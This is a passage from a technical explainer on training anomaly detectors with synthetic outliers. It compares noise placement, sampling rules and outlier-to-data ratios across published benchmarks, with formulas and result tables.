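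| Features | PSM | PUMP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer only, no language model | 0.669 | 0.460 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.496 | 0.802 |
| GPT-2, standard fine-tuning | 0.499 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2, light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.697 | 0.839 |

On the pump data, changing only the features takes the detector from below chance to quite good. On the server data, GPT-2 without the right fine-tuning is worse than no language model. The light fine-tuning uses only the loss on normal windows, so the features cannot adapt to the outliers. Hermary and colleagues restricted the loss this way to keep the features from collapsing or overfitting.

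Their ablations do not show whether plain Gaussian noise would have done as well as the trained outliers. *TPA-AD* (2026) reports that random pseudo-anomalies did worse overall than its designed ones on vibration data from machine bearings.

### Choosing the space and the scale

With about ten features or fewer, it is sensible to start by adding noise to the raw inputs, as Sipple's results for building equipment suggest. For photographs and text, a pretrained network usually provides better features than one trained on a small data set. There is no obvious pretrained network for a wide table of payments or network records, so an autoencoder's latent space is the natural choice if the training data are reasonably clean.

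Before adding noise to a feature space, it is worth running a few real anomalies, or normal inputs with a deliberate and realistic fault, through the encoder and comparing their features with those of normal data. If the features coincide, no noise in that space will help. Input noise adds little overhead and can be kept alongside feature noise, as DA³D does, since an absurd input could otherwise end up with features like those of normal data.

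A noise scale can only be judged relative to the scale of the features. DA³D's standard deviation of 2 is more than 100 times SimpleNet's 0.015, yet each was the best setting for its own method. Standardising each feature, or fitting a covariance matrix as VOS does, makes the noise scale easier to interpret. For noise added to real points, the typical distance between neighbouring normal points is a reasonable first guess at the length of the noise vector. In $d$ dimensions, that gives a standard deviation per feature of the distance divided by $\sqrt d$. From there, one can try scales a factor of two apart.

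The classifier's loss on held-out normal data and fresh noise helps rule out scales that are too small. With equal numbers of both, an average cross-entropy close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means the classifier can't tell them apart. A loss close to zero doesn't show that a scale is good, for the same reason as with pixel noise. If several scales pass this check, choosing between them requires some real anomalies that were not used in training.

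## How close to the normal data the outliers should be

SimpleNet and GLASS place their outliers a short distance from real normal points, while the basic recipe scatters them across the whole input space and beyond. Some researchers argue that only outliers close to the normal data are useful for training, since a classifier can reject distant ones without learning much. Others argue that close outliers overlap the normal data and cause false alarms. Sampling rules can also place outliers at the same distance but in very different directions.

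### Six sampling rules

The simplest rule draws each feature uniformly between its lowest and highest normal value. According to Steinbuss and Böhm, some researchers widen this range by 10% or 20%. This takes almost no computation, but a box fits most data poorly. If the normal data fill a ball that just touches the sides of the box, the ball takes up 79% of the box with two features, 0.25% with ten and about one forty-millionth with twenty. With many features, most outliers therefore land in the corners, and the classifier gets few examples near the boundary it has to learn.

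Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, proposed drawing outliers from the smallest ball that encloses the normal data. Their method first draws a point $x$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ features, which gives a random direction. It then adjusts the distance from the centre:

$$x' = u^{1/d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

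where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The exponent is $1/d$ because a share $r^d$ of a unit ball's volume lies within radius $r$. (The paper prints $2/d$, which would crowd the points towards the centre.) The last step scales and shifts the points to fit the enclosing ball.

Finding the smallest ball that encloses the normal data requires an optimisation, and a single extreme point can enlarge the ball. The ball can also be larger than a box around the same data. If the data fill a ten-dimensional cube, the ball has about 250 times the cube's volume.

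Tax and Duin used these outliers to tune a one-class detector, not to train a classifier. The share of outliers the detector accepts estimates the volume it encloses. They chose the settings that minimized the average of this share and the estimated share of normal data rejected. For handwritten digits, reduced from 1,024 pixels to about 30 features, they needed 100,000 outliers for a reasonable estimate. They warn that training a classifier on such outliers requires enough of them in every direction, a classifier that forms a closed boundary, and some protection against outliers that fall among the normal data.

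A single wide Gaussian takes as little computation as the box and needs no hard limits, but in many dimensions its points form a shell far from its center. Pham and colleagues also removed the middle, so that every feature of every outlier lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. These outliers have no ordinary values, whereas a fraudulent payment may be unusual in only one feature. By contrast, one version of Hempstalk and colleagues' method fits a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the normal data in each feature, so the outliers are no more spread out than real payments.

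Another rule is to add noise to copies of normal points. The outliers then follow the shape of the data automatically, but someone has to choose the scale of the noise. Neugebauer and colleagues keep a noisy copy only if it is at least a minimum distance from every normal point. This avoids outliers that nearly coincide with normal points, but it requires a nearest-neighbour search for each candidate.

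Shuffling needs no scale because it builds each outlier from real values, taking each feature from a different, randomly chosen normal point. An outlier might combine the price of a necklace with the merchant code of a coffee shop. Every value is realistic on its own, so the classifier can only succeed by learning how the features relate. If the features are independent, the shuffled points have the same distribution as the normal data and the classifier learns nothing.

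Shuffling can also lead the classifier to treat extreme points as normal when features are correlated. Suppose two features each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The density ratio of normal to shuffled data is 2.3 at the centre and 0.0003 at $(1, -1)$, so the ideal classifier correctly flags the second point, which breaks the correlation. But at $(4, 4)$ the ratio is about 4,500. Such a point is extremely rare in the normal data but even rarer in the shuffled data, so the classifier scores it as more normal than an average payment. A fitted Gaussian with independent features has the same fault. Mixing in some uniform outliers would help, since they cover the extremes that shuffled data rarely reaches.

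The rules that need the most computation look for the edge of the normal data. In a method by Bánhalmi and colleagues, a point is on the edge if a flat surface can separate it from its $k$ nearest neighbours. The method then pushes other points outwards past the nearest edge point. The edge test takes one small optimisation per point, and it stops distinguishing edge points in high dimensions, because almost every point passes when there are at least as many features as neighbours.

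Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator, can also find the edge. Steinbuss and Böhm describe two such methods, by Dai and colleagues (2017) and Lee and colleagues (2018), that share one idea. In Dai and colleagues' version, the generator minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[\ln p(\tilde x)\,\mathbf 1_{p(\tilde x) > \varepsilon}\big] + \mathbb E\big[\ln(1 - D(\tilde x))\big],$$

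where $\tilde x$ is a generated point, $p$ an estimate of the normal density and $D$ the discriminator's probability that the point is real. The second term draws points towards the normal data, and the first penalises them wherever the density exceeds $\varepsilon$. *Fence GAN* (Ngo and colleagues, 2019) instead rewards the generator for points that get a fixed, intermediate score from the discriminator, with a penalty for bunching together. These methods require training at least two networks, and if the estimate of the edge is wrong, the outliers land among the normal data.

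### What near outliers cost

Lee and colleagues' method and *Fence GAN* are both based on the view that outliers are most useful at the edge of the normal data. Steinbuss and Böhm illustrate the reasoning with two outliers. The distant one is trivial to classify and may pull the classifier's boundary away from the normal data, while the close one shows where the boundary should be.

Placing outliers close to the normal data makes the classifier reject more normal data. Suppose one-dimensional normal data have standard deviation 1 and the outliers are normal points plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier puts its boundary at ±1.06 and rejects 29% of normal data, compared with 11.6% in the earlier example, where the outliers came from a Gaussian of standard deviation 3.

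Raising the threshold corrects the number of false alarms, but near outliers also make the ranking of points less reliable. With them, the ideal score rises only from 0.47 at the centre to 0.69 at three standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.95 with the wide Gaussian. A classifier trained on a limited sample makes errors in its scores, and these errors change the ranking more easily when the true differences are small.

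Near outliers may also guarantee detection only in a thin layer around the normal data. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (Ye, Li et al., 2025) proves a condition under which an outlier helps a classifier detect a real anomaly. If the classifier scores the outlier above the threshold by a margin $\gamma$, and its score changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance, it must also flag every anomaly within $\gamma/B$ of the outlier. But if it accepts a normal point at distance $\delta$ from the outlier, its score has to fall by at least $\gamma$ over that distance. So $B$ is at least $\gamma/\delta$, and the guaranteed reach $\gamma/B$ is at most $\delta$. The classifier may well flag points farther out, but the training data don't guarantee it.

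Researchers also disagree about how to refine a set of outliers after drawing it. Fan and colleagues train a trial classifier and replace the outliers that it classifies as normal with new ones, which moves the set away from the normal data. Abe and colleagues train a series of classifiers and favour points on which the earlier ones disagree, which moves the set closer to the normal data.

### Lessons from noise-contrastive estimation

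Statisticians have studied a more precise version of this question. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, estimates the unknown parameters $\theta$ of a formula $p_\theta(x)$ for the density of the data. The method trains a classifier to separate the data from noise of known density $q$, but the classifier must have the form $q/(p_\theta + q)$. The best parameters for the classifier are then also the best parameters for the density. Different kinds of noise can be compared by how accurate the estimate of $\theta$ is for a given amount of data.

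Take Gaussian data with standard deviation 1 in each feature and an unknown mean, and an equal number of noise points from a Gaussian with the same centre. With many samples, the variance of the estimated mean of one feature is proportional to

$$\left(\int x_1^2\,\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}\,dx\right)^{-1},$$

where $x_1$ is that feature's distance from its true mean. The fraction is never larger than the smaller of the two densities, so a place contributes only if data and noise are both reasonably common there. The table shows the variance relative to noise with the same distribution as the data.

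| Standard deviation of the noise | One feature | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 15 |

The width of the noise hardly matters with one feature, but with ten, noise three times as wide as the data requires about 15 times as many samples for the same accuracy, because so few points fall where the two distributions overlap. The problem is more severe with images, where the noise and the data are perfectly separable.

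The table also shows that noise identical to the data isn't the best choice. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) made this point in general in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*. They showed that the best noise can differ from the data and even belong to a different family of distributions. When noise points far outnumber data points and there is one parameter to estimate, the best noise density is

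$$q^*(x) \propto p(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}\right|.$$

For the mean of a one-feature Gaussian, this noise density is proportional to $p(x)\,|x|$, which is zero at the centre and peaks one standard deviation to either side. Points at the centre contain almost no information about whether the mean should move left or right. Even with equal numbers of data and noise points, the estimated mean has a variance 22% lower with this noise than with noise that copies the data distribution.

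These results favour noise close to the normal data, but they rely on having the right formula for the density. Learning the mean of a Gaussian also gives its density a hundred standard deviations away, even though there was no noise there. An ordinary neural classifier has no such formula and must extrapolate, so it also needs outliers in the places where anomalies may appear.

Noise-contrastive estimation also has the advantage of using the noise's known density $q$. Multiplying the density ratio by $q$ recovers the density of the normal data, which can rank anomalies even if the noise has the same distribution as the data, making the ratio 1 everywhere. Hempstalk and colleagues, who regard the distribution of the normal data as the ideal one for outliers, combine their classifier with a density estimate in this way. Steinbuss and Böhm leave open how similar outliers can be to the normal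 data and still be useful.

### Eleven rules on sixteen data sets

Steinbuss and Böhm compared 11 sampling rules on 16 public data sets with 5 to 166 features. They kept at most 1,000 points from each data set, scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and trained on 70% of the normal points. For most rules, they used as many outliers as normal training points.

They used the outliers to build three detectors. Two were support vector machines trained to separate normal points from outliers, one with default settings and one with tuned settings. They trained the third, a one-class support vector machine, only on normal points and used the outliers to choose its settings, much as Tax and Duin had done. The three performed about equally well, with mean results of 0.29 to 0.31.

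These figures are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), which measure the correlation between predicted and true labels. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The table's last column gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the MCC and the number of features. A negative value means the rule tended to do worse on data with more features.

| Outliers in training | Mean MCC | Correlation with number of features |
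|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each feature | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Normal points plus scaled Gaussian noise | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Shuffled features | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Normal points with two features at their extremes | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Uniform in small balls around normal points | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Edge points pushed outwards | 0.28 | −0.23 |
| Evenly spaced over a box | 0.26 | −0.24 |
| Uniform box | 0.26 | −0.28 |
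| Uniform ball | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Gaussian with the middle removed | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Normal points plus small uniform noise | 0.11 | −0.06 |

The most distant outliers tie for last place with some of the closest. The distant ones come from Pham and colleagues' method, which draws every feature from the tails of a Gaussian. The close ones come from small uniform noise, which moves each feature by no more than a tenth of its range. Steinbuss and Böhm suspect that these outliers are too close to normal points. The best rules for generating outliers keep roughly the spread of the normal data but disturb the relations between features, and they still perform well as the number of features grows. Drawing outliers from a ball gave no improvement over drawing them from a box.

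The second-placed rule may have done well partly because of an unintended effect of its formula, which divides each random shift by a sum of Gaussian values that is sometimes close to zero. With ten features of equal spread, half the shifts are shorter than about 0.3, but roughly one in 13 is longer than 2, twice the full range of a feature. The rule therefore produces mostly outliers close to the normal data, with a few very distant ones.

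The ranking has a serious limitation, because each average weights tests on real and artificial outliers equally. The detectors averaged 0.21 on the real outliers and 0.38 on the artificial ones. How well a training rule did also depended strongly on the type of outlier, so the order might change if only real outliers counted. The MCC also depends on the detector's threshold. Near outliers cause many false alarms at the default threshold, and resetting it on held-out normal data would avoid some of them.

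Results differed even more between data sets than between rules. The mean MCC was 0.61 for blocks of page layout and 0.13 for hepatitis patients. Steinbuss and Böhm also measured how much of the variation each factor accounts for once the others are set aside. The figure was 0.62 for the data set, 0.54 for the sampling rule, 0.45 for the combination of the two and 0.01 for the type of classifier. The high figure for the combination means that a rule that works well on one data set may do badly on another, and they advise against simply using the best overall rule for every data set.

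The survey leaves out the GAN methods, including Lee and colleagues', because training them takes too much computing power. It also leaves out Fan and colleagues' near misses, because generating them took more than 50 seconds for 650 points with 30 continuous features.

### Near and random outliers on 36 data sets

Ye and colleagues compared sampling rules by how well real anomalies ranked, which avoids the threshold problem. Their own method, LLM-DAS, gives a language model a description of a detector, but none of the data, and asks it to write a program that creates outliers the detector would miss. The program typically starts from the normal points with the highest anomaly scores and alters them to exploit a weakness of the detector.

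The detector does not train on the outliers. A separate classifier learns to tell them from normal data. The detector's and classifier's scores are each scaled to the range from 0 to 1, then added to give the final anomaly score. Half the normal data was used for training, and by default the number of outliers was 10% of the number of normal training samples.

In a comparison on 36 tabular data sets, three simpler rules replaced the program. The Gaussian rule adds Gaussian noise to normal points, and the random rule scatters points over a box somewhat larger than the normal range. The SMOTE rule picks a normal point and one of its normal neighbours, and places the outlier between 0.5 and 1.5 times the way from the point to its neighbour. The next table gives the mean area under the precision–recall curve, a measure very similar to AP.

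| Detector | No outliers | Gaussian | Random | SMOTE | LLM-DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Isolation forest | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| DRL, a neural detector | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

For all three detectors, random outliers beat Gaussian ones on average and on 21 to 23 of the 36 data sets. Ye and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in advance, so a better value might have narrowed the gap. SMOTE did worst, which isn't surprising, since many of its outliers lie between two normal neighbours and probably should count as normal.

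All three simple rules made DRL worse. This may be partly because the sum gives both scores equal weight, so a poor classifier can spoil a good detector's results. DRL alone scored 0.98 on Shuttle, the nine-feature data set that Sipple also used. Adding a classifier trained on random outliers raised this to 0.99, but adding one trained on Gaussian or SMOTE outliers lowered it to 0.09. On the Vowels data, however, all three classifiers raised DRL's score from 0.45 to over 0.8.

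Near outliers worked best when a program targeted them at a weakness. When the researchers asked the language model for easy outliers far from the normal data, the means for the three detectors fell to 0.57, 0.60 and 0.68. When they asked it to alter randomly chosen normal points instead of borderline ones, the means were 0.61, 0.48 and 0.65. For isolation forest and DRL, near outliers made from random points did worse than distant ones.

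Another experiment varied the difficulty of the outliers directly. On diabetes data (Pima), PCA's result improved from 0.70 to 0.75 with hard outliers and to 0.73 with easy ones. On heart data (Cardio), hard outliers reduced it from 0.86 to 0.83, while easy ones left it unchanged. The researchers explain such failures by how far the real anomalies are from the normal data. In Cardio the anomalies are already far away, and the hard outliers were closer to the normal data than the anomalies were. In Pima the outliers were about six times as far away as the anomalies.

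That explanation is plausible but doesn't cover every case. On the Musk data, the synthetic outliers for isolation forest were about an eighth as far from the normal data as the real anomalies, yet the result rose from 0.53 to 1.00. Measuring these distances also requires real anomalies, which someone using synthetic outliers may not have.

The direction of the outliers seems to matter as much as their distance. Ye and colleagues simulated four kinds of anomaly around the same normal data and measured how closely the program's outliers matched each kind. For isolation forest, the outliers best matched anomalies that break the relations between features, as shuffling does, and the detector's score on these anomalies rose from 0.42 to 0.70. The outliers least matched anomalies scattered uniformly over the whole range, and the score on those rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

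### Random outliers for bearing faults

*TPA-AD* uses outliers to learn a feature space for vibration readings from machine bearings. It first trains a network to reconstruct normal stretches of 512 readings. To make an outlier, it takes a normal stretch and exaggerates its difference from its reconstruction until the reconstruction error reaches a target near the top of the normal range. It spreads the targets over this range so that the outliers vary in difficulty.

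A second network then converts each stretch to a vector $z$. It trains on triplets made up of a normal stretch $z^a$, a normal neighbour $z^+$ and an outlier $z^-$, with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; \|z^a - z^+\| - \|z^a - z^-\| + m\big).$$

The loss is zero once the outlier is farther away than the neighbour by at least the margin $m$. A second term of the same form uses a distant normal stretch in place of the outlier. The outliers are used only in training, and the anomaly score is the average distance to the five nearest normal stretches. Distant outliers would soon satisfy the margin and stop contributing to the loss, which is a reason to use near ones with this method.

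The next table compares AUC on faults in a train's running gear (HTBF) and on one bearing run until it failed (XJTU-SY). The template method inserts standard disturbances such as trends and altered shapes.

| Outliers | HTBF | XJTU-SY |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled reconstruction error | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Templates (CARLA) | 0.969 | 0.960 |
| Random | 0.842 | 0.991 |

Random outliers were much worse on HTBF, where readings from five sensors change with operating conditions as well as with faults. On the single worn bearing, random outliers had the best AUC by a small margin, but the controlled outliers had a higher area under the precision–recall curve (0.995 against 0.991). Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences this small mean little.

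The direction of the controlled outliers was also a problem. On a third data set, from an industrial gearbox, they lay mostly to one side of the normal data in a two-dimensional plot of the feature space, while many of the real faults were mixed in with the normal readings.

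## How many outliers to add, and how to combine them with known anomalies

Known anomalies can also lie mostly to one side of the normal data. If all of a bank's labelled frauds are unusually large payments, a classifier trained on them and on ordinary payments learns to flag large payments, but nothing in its training teaches it to flag the tiny payments that thieves use to test stolen card numbers.

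### A boundary on one side only

Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and known faults follow a Gaussian with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. With equal numbers of each in training, the ideal score is

$$\hat y^*(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,8-4x}},$$

which reaches 0.5 at $x = 2$. The classifier flags every reading above 2 and accepts every reading below it. A reading of −6 is obviously wrong, but its score is about $10^{-14}$, while a typical reading of 0 gets 0.0003. The further a reading drops, the more normal it appears.

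If we replace half of the known faults with noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the density of the anomaly class becomes half that of the known faults plus a constant 0.025. The classifier then accepts readings from about −2.35 to 2.01, where the density of normal data is higher than that of the anomaly class. The reading of −6 now scores above 0.999999. The classifier rejects only slightly more normal readings, 3.1% instead of 2.3%, and still misses about 2.3% of known faults.

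For a fairer comparison, each threshold in the next table is set so that the ideal classifier rejects exactly 1% of normal readings. The table shows the share of faults caught, including faults around −4, which did not appear in training.

| Anomalies in training | Known faults, around 4 | Unseen faults, around −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults only | 95% | None |
| Half known faults, half noise | 94% | 87% |
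| Ten noise points per known fault | 93% | 92% |
| Noise only | 92% | 92% |

Without noise, all of the permitted false alarms are high readings. Adding noise moves some of them to the low side, so the detector catches slightly fewer of the known faults. These faults are still easy to catch because normal readings around 4 are so rare. If the known faults were centred on 2, training on them alone would catch 37% of them, compared with 28% for noise alone, so mixing in noise would lower the detection rate by more.

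The noise helps only within the range it covers. Below −10, the ideal classifier again accepts every reading, because normal readings there, though extremely rare, are still more common than known faults. A range check would catch these readings.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows the same problem with coloured digits. Normal images were red digits of any kind and the digit 1 in any colour. A classifier trained against only the blue anomalies largely learned to detect blue, and had an AUC of 0.75 on anomalies of all colours. One trained with auxiliary outliers instead of the blue anomalies had an AUC of 0.98.

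### What noise adds in theory

In *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Lau and colleagues call this the "false negative modeling" problem. Their remedy is to treat the anomaly class as a mixture. If $p^-$ is the density of known anomalies, $q$ the density of the noise and $\beta$ the share of known anomalies in the class, the class has density

$$g(x) = \beta\,p^-(x) + (1-\beta)\,q(x).$$

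With a share $s$ of normal data in training, the ideal score is then

$$\hat y^*(x) = \frac{(1-s)\,g(x)}{s\,p(x) + (1-s)\,g(x)}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the noise-only classifier of the earlier sections, and $\beta = 1$ gives an ordinary supervised one. For values in between, a point gets a high score if it resembles a known anomaly or if normal data are rare near it.

The noise also removes jumps in the ideal score that can arise where normal data and known anomalies both have zero density. Without noise, the score there is zero divided by zero, and it can jump at the edge of such a region. For example, suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, the density of normal data falls linearly from 4 at $x = 0$ to zero at $x = 0.5$, and the density of known anomalies rises linearly from zero at $x = 0.5$ to 4 at $x = 1$. Both densities are continuous, but the ideal score jumps from 0 to 1 at $x =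 0.5$. A neural network computes a continuous function, so however large it is, its output must be wrong by at least one half somewhere near the jump.

If uniform noise replaces half of the known anomalies, the denominator can no longer reach zero. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous examples, the ideal score on the left half becomes

$$\hat y^*(x) = \frac{1}{9 - 16x},$$

which rises smoothly from 0.11 at 0 to 1 at 0.5, and stays at 1 from there on. The boundary moves slightly into the normal data, to 0.4375.

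Lau and colleagues use this continuity to prove that the classification error of a suitable ReLU network approaches the lowest possible value at an optimal rate as the numbers of normal examples, known anomalies and synthetic outliers grow.

The jump probably matters more for the proof than in practice. In the example, a network could put its boundary very close to 0.5 and misclassify almost nothing, since there are hardly any data near the jump. The gap in the anomaly class is more serious, because the theorem only bounds the error on the mixture of normal data, known anomalies and noise. An unseen type of fraud affects that error only if some noise falls near it, which is unlikely when the data have many features.

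### What noise added in experiments

Lau and colleagues tested the idea on five data sets, including NSL-KDD (network traffic) and AdvBench (harmful requests to language models). They trained several classification-based detectors on normal data and known anomalies, with and without synthetic outliers.

Adding the outliers improved a plain classifier's detection of 19 of the 24 unseen types and 5 of the 7 known types. If the outliers made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least 19 of 24 would improve about once in 300 tries, and at least 5 of 7 about once in four. The result on unseen types is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because each trained network is tested on several unseen types and its results tend to rise and fall together. The evidence for a benefit on unseen types is still fairly good, but the results on known types could easily be luck.

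Two other detectors gained little from the noise. The autoencoding binary classifier (ABC) learns to reconstruct normal data well and known anomalies badly. Deep SAD learns features in which normal data lie close to a fixed centre and known anomalies lie far from it. Both already have some way to flag an input that resembles neither class, ABC because it fails to reconstruct the input and Deep SAD because the input's features are far from the centre. That may be why the noise helped them less.

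In an earlier experiment with equality separators on NSL-KDD, adding generated outliers had the opposite effect and made every type of attack harder to detect. The known attacks in that experiment were denial-of-service attacks, which are numerous and distinctive. In the 2025 results, the known attacks were attempts to seize administrator rights, which are very rare, although the paper's text says they were remote access attacks. Generated outliers may help more when the known attacks represent the other types poorly, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this directly.

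Combining synthetic outliers with known anomalies is a much older idea. Fan and colleagues trained their rule learner on normal connections, known intrusions and synthetic near misses together. The resulting model was as accurate on known intrusions as one trained without the near misses. It also detected at least half of the unknown classes of intrusion, with an accuracy of 75% to 100% in each.

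### When labelled anomalies do harm

Training on a few known anomalies can make a detector worse than training on none. Ye, Chen and Zheng measured this in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) by comparing detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one labelled type of anomaly.

One experiment used 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST as normal data and 600 pictures of another garment as labelled anomalies. Deep SVDD, the detector without labels, scores an image by how far its features lie from a centre, and Deep SAD extends it to use labelled anomalies. Each detector's threshold rejected 5% of held-out tops. The table gives recall, the share of each type of anomaly that the detector caught, averaged over 100 runs. In the last column, half of the labelled anomalies were shirts and half were sneakers.

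| Type of anomaly | No labels | Shirts labelled | Sneakers labelled | Both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
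| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labelling shirts made the detector far better at catching pullovers and coats but far worse at catching sneakers and boots, most of which it now missed. Mean recall over the eight types other than shirts hardly changed, going from 0.38 to 0.40, so the average alone doesn't show these losses.

Labelling sneakers did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the labelled anomalies are to the normal data. Shirts look very much like tops, so the network has to change its scores drastically to separate them, while a smaller change is enough for sneakers because they already look different. The threshold probably adds to the harm. Once the network gives high scores to anything like a shirt, some ordinary tops get high scores too, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 5%. A boot whose score stayed the same could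 then fall below it.

The effect was even larger for misuse of a mobile phone network's radio spectrum. When the labelled anomalies were one kind of narrowband attack, which resembled normal use, recall on another narrowband attack rose from 0.02 to 0.93. But recall on two kinds of wideband attack fell from 0.99 without labels to 0.38 and 0.50. Labelling a wideband attack instead changed little, and left recall on the narrowband attacks at 0.06 or less.

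Autoencoder-based detectors showed the same pattern, though not for every type of anomaly. With shirts labelled, an autoencoder's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.07 on trousers, but only from 0.98 to 0.90 on boots.

Labelling more than one type of anomaly restored most of the lost recall. When 90% of the labelled anomalies were shirts and 10% were sneakers, Deep SAD's recall was 0.87 on boots and 0.84 on sandals, and it kept nearly all of its gain on pullovers and coats. Recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, stayed at 0.10 or below in every mixture.

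None of these experiments included synthetic outliers, so we don't know how much noise would have helped with trousers. Random pixels probably wouldn't have changed much, because they are so far from any garment. Noise in a suitable feature space is more likely to help, but Deep SAD's weak results in the 2025 experiments are a reason not to expect too much.

### Choosing the number and the weight

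The number of outliers and their weight in the loss have different effects. A larger number gives the classifier a more accurate picture of the noise distribution, while the weight determines which mixture it learns and therefore where the ideal boundary lies. One can set them separately by averaging the loss within each group first:

$$L = s\,\bar\ell_{\text{normal}} + (1-s)\left[\beta\,\bar\ell_{\text{known}} + (1-\beta)\,\bar\ell_{\text{noise}}\right].$$

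Each $\bar\ell$ is the mean cross-entropy over one group of examples. The factor $\lambda$ in A³'s loss similarly adjusts the weight of the noise.

Lau and colleagues recommend adding as many synthetic outliers as there are real training examples, counting both normal data and known anomalies. They tested amounts from zero to 20 times the real data, and used three times the real data for AdvBench. Their recommendation agrees with the earlier bound for noise alone, which stops improving once noise points outnumber normal points.

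Sipple's best ratios were 30 noise points per normal point on the nine-feature Shuttle data and 60 on the 36-feature Satellite data. But much of this noise falls outside the normal ranges. By the shares calculated earlier, Shuttle had about 13 noise points inside those ranges for every normal point and Satellite had about two, so the higher ratio put less noise near the normal data. Zhou and colleagues object that Sipple tested only a small range of proportions and gives no guide to choosing one.

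No single ratio of outliers to data is best for every problem. Chehab and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of samples between data and noise when estimating a density. They found that an equal split is best if the noise has the same distribution as the data, but generally not otherwise. Their results are for estimating a single parameter, so they don't provide a formula for anomaly detectors, but they are a reason to try several ratios.

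According to Sipple, a classifier trained with too little noise relative to normal data learns to accept anomalies hidden in the training data, while too much noise fills the normal region, especially when there are few features. In the sensor example, suppose the noise points are the only counterexamples and every point has equal weight. At eight noise points per normal reading, the noise is denser than the normal data even at 0, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags every possible reading.

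Setting the threshold on held-out normal data solves this for an ideal classifier. But a real network has to learn from contradictory labels for nearly identical points, which makes its scores less reliable where normal data are most common. Reducing the total weight of the noise is better than discarding noise points because it keeps the rest of the space covered.

Too much noise can also dilute the known anomalies, and adjusting the threshold can't correct this, because changing $\beta$ changes the order of the scores. In an extreme case, if a bank trained on all 284,807 payments in the card data and followed the equal-number rule without weights, its 492 frauds would make up only 0.17% of the anomaly class. The training loss would then depend very little on whether the classifier separated those frauds from ordinary payments.

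With $s$ and $\beta$ both at one half, each fraud would count about 289 times as much as an ordinary payment, and each noise point about half as much. The frauds would then influence training again, but the network could memorise 492 examples that it sees so often. Strong regularisation and a separate set of frauds for testing are therefore important. If the score keeps improving on the training frauds but gets worse on the test frauds, $\beta$ is probably too high.

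An even split between known anomalies and noise is a reasonable start. In the sensor example, it lowered recall on known faults by one percentage point and raised recall on unseen faults by 87, though the tradeoff will rarely be this favorable on real data with many features. How much to change this split depends on how well the labels cover the anomalies that matter. *FlexTab* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model for tables, compared a version trained for anomaly detection with models trained for ordinary classification. The anomaly version performed better when only 1% of the anomalies had labels, but fell slightly behind as the labeled share approached 100%.

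A bank whose labels cover most kinds of fraud can give those labels more weight. Their variety matters more than their number, as the few sneakers among the shirts showed. If hundreds of labelled frauds all follow one scheme, the bank should keep a substantial weight on the noise and compare recall for each type of fraud with that of a detector trained without labels. It also has to reset the threshold after any change to $s$ or $\beta$, because scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

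## Using real unrelated data in place of noise

Outlier exposure trains a detector on real, unrelated data, called auxiliary outliers, instead of noise. Random pixels and characters look nothing like real photographs and sentences, which are available online in almost unlimited numbers. For example, a detector that should accept only pictures of cats could learn from cat pictures and a large collection of pictures of other things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and tested it on images and text.

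### Choosing and cleaning the data

The auxiliary data should be varied and have the same format as the normal data. For small colour pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web. For larger photographs they used ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 kinds of object, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia.

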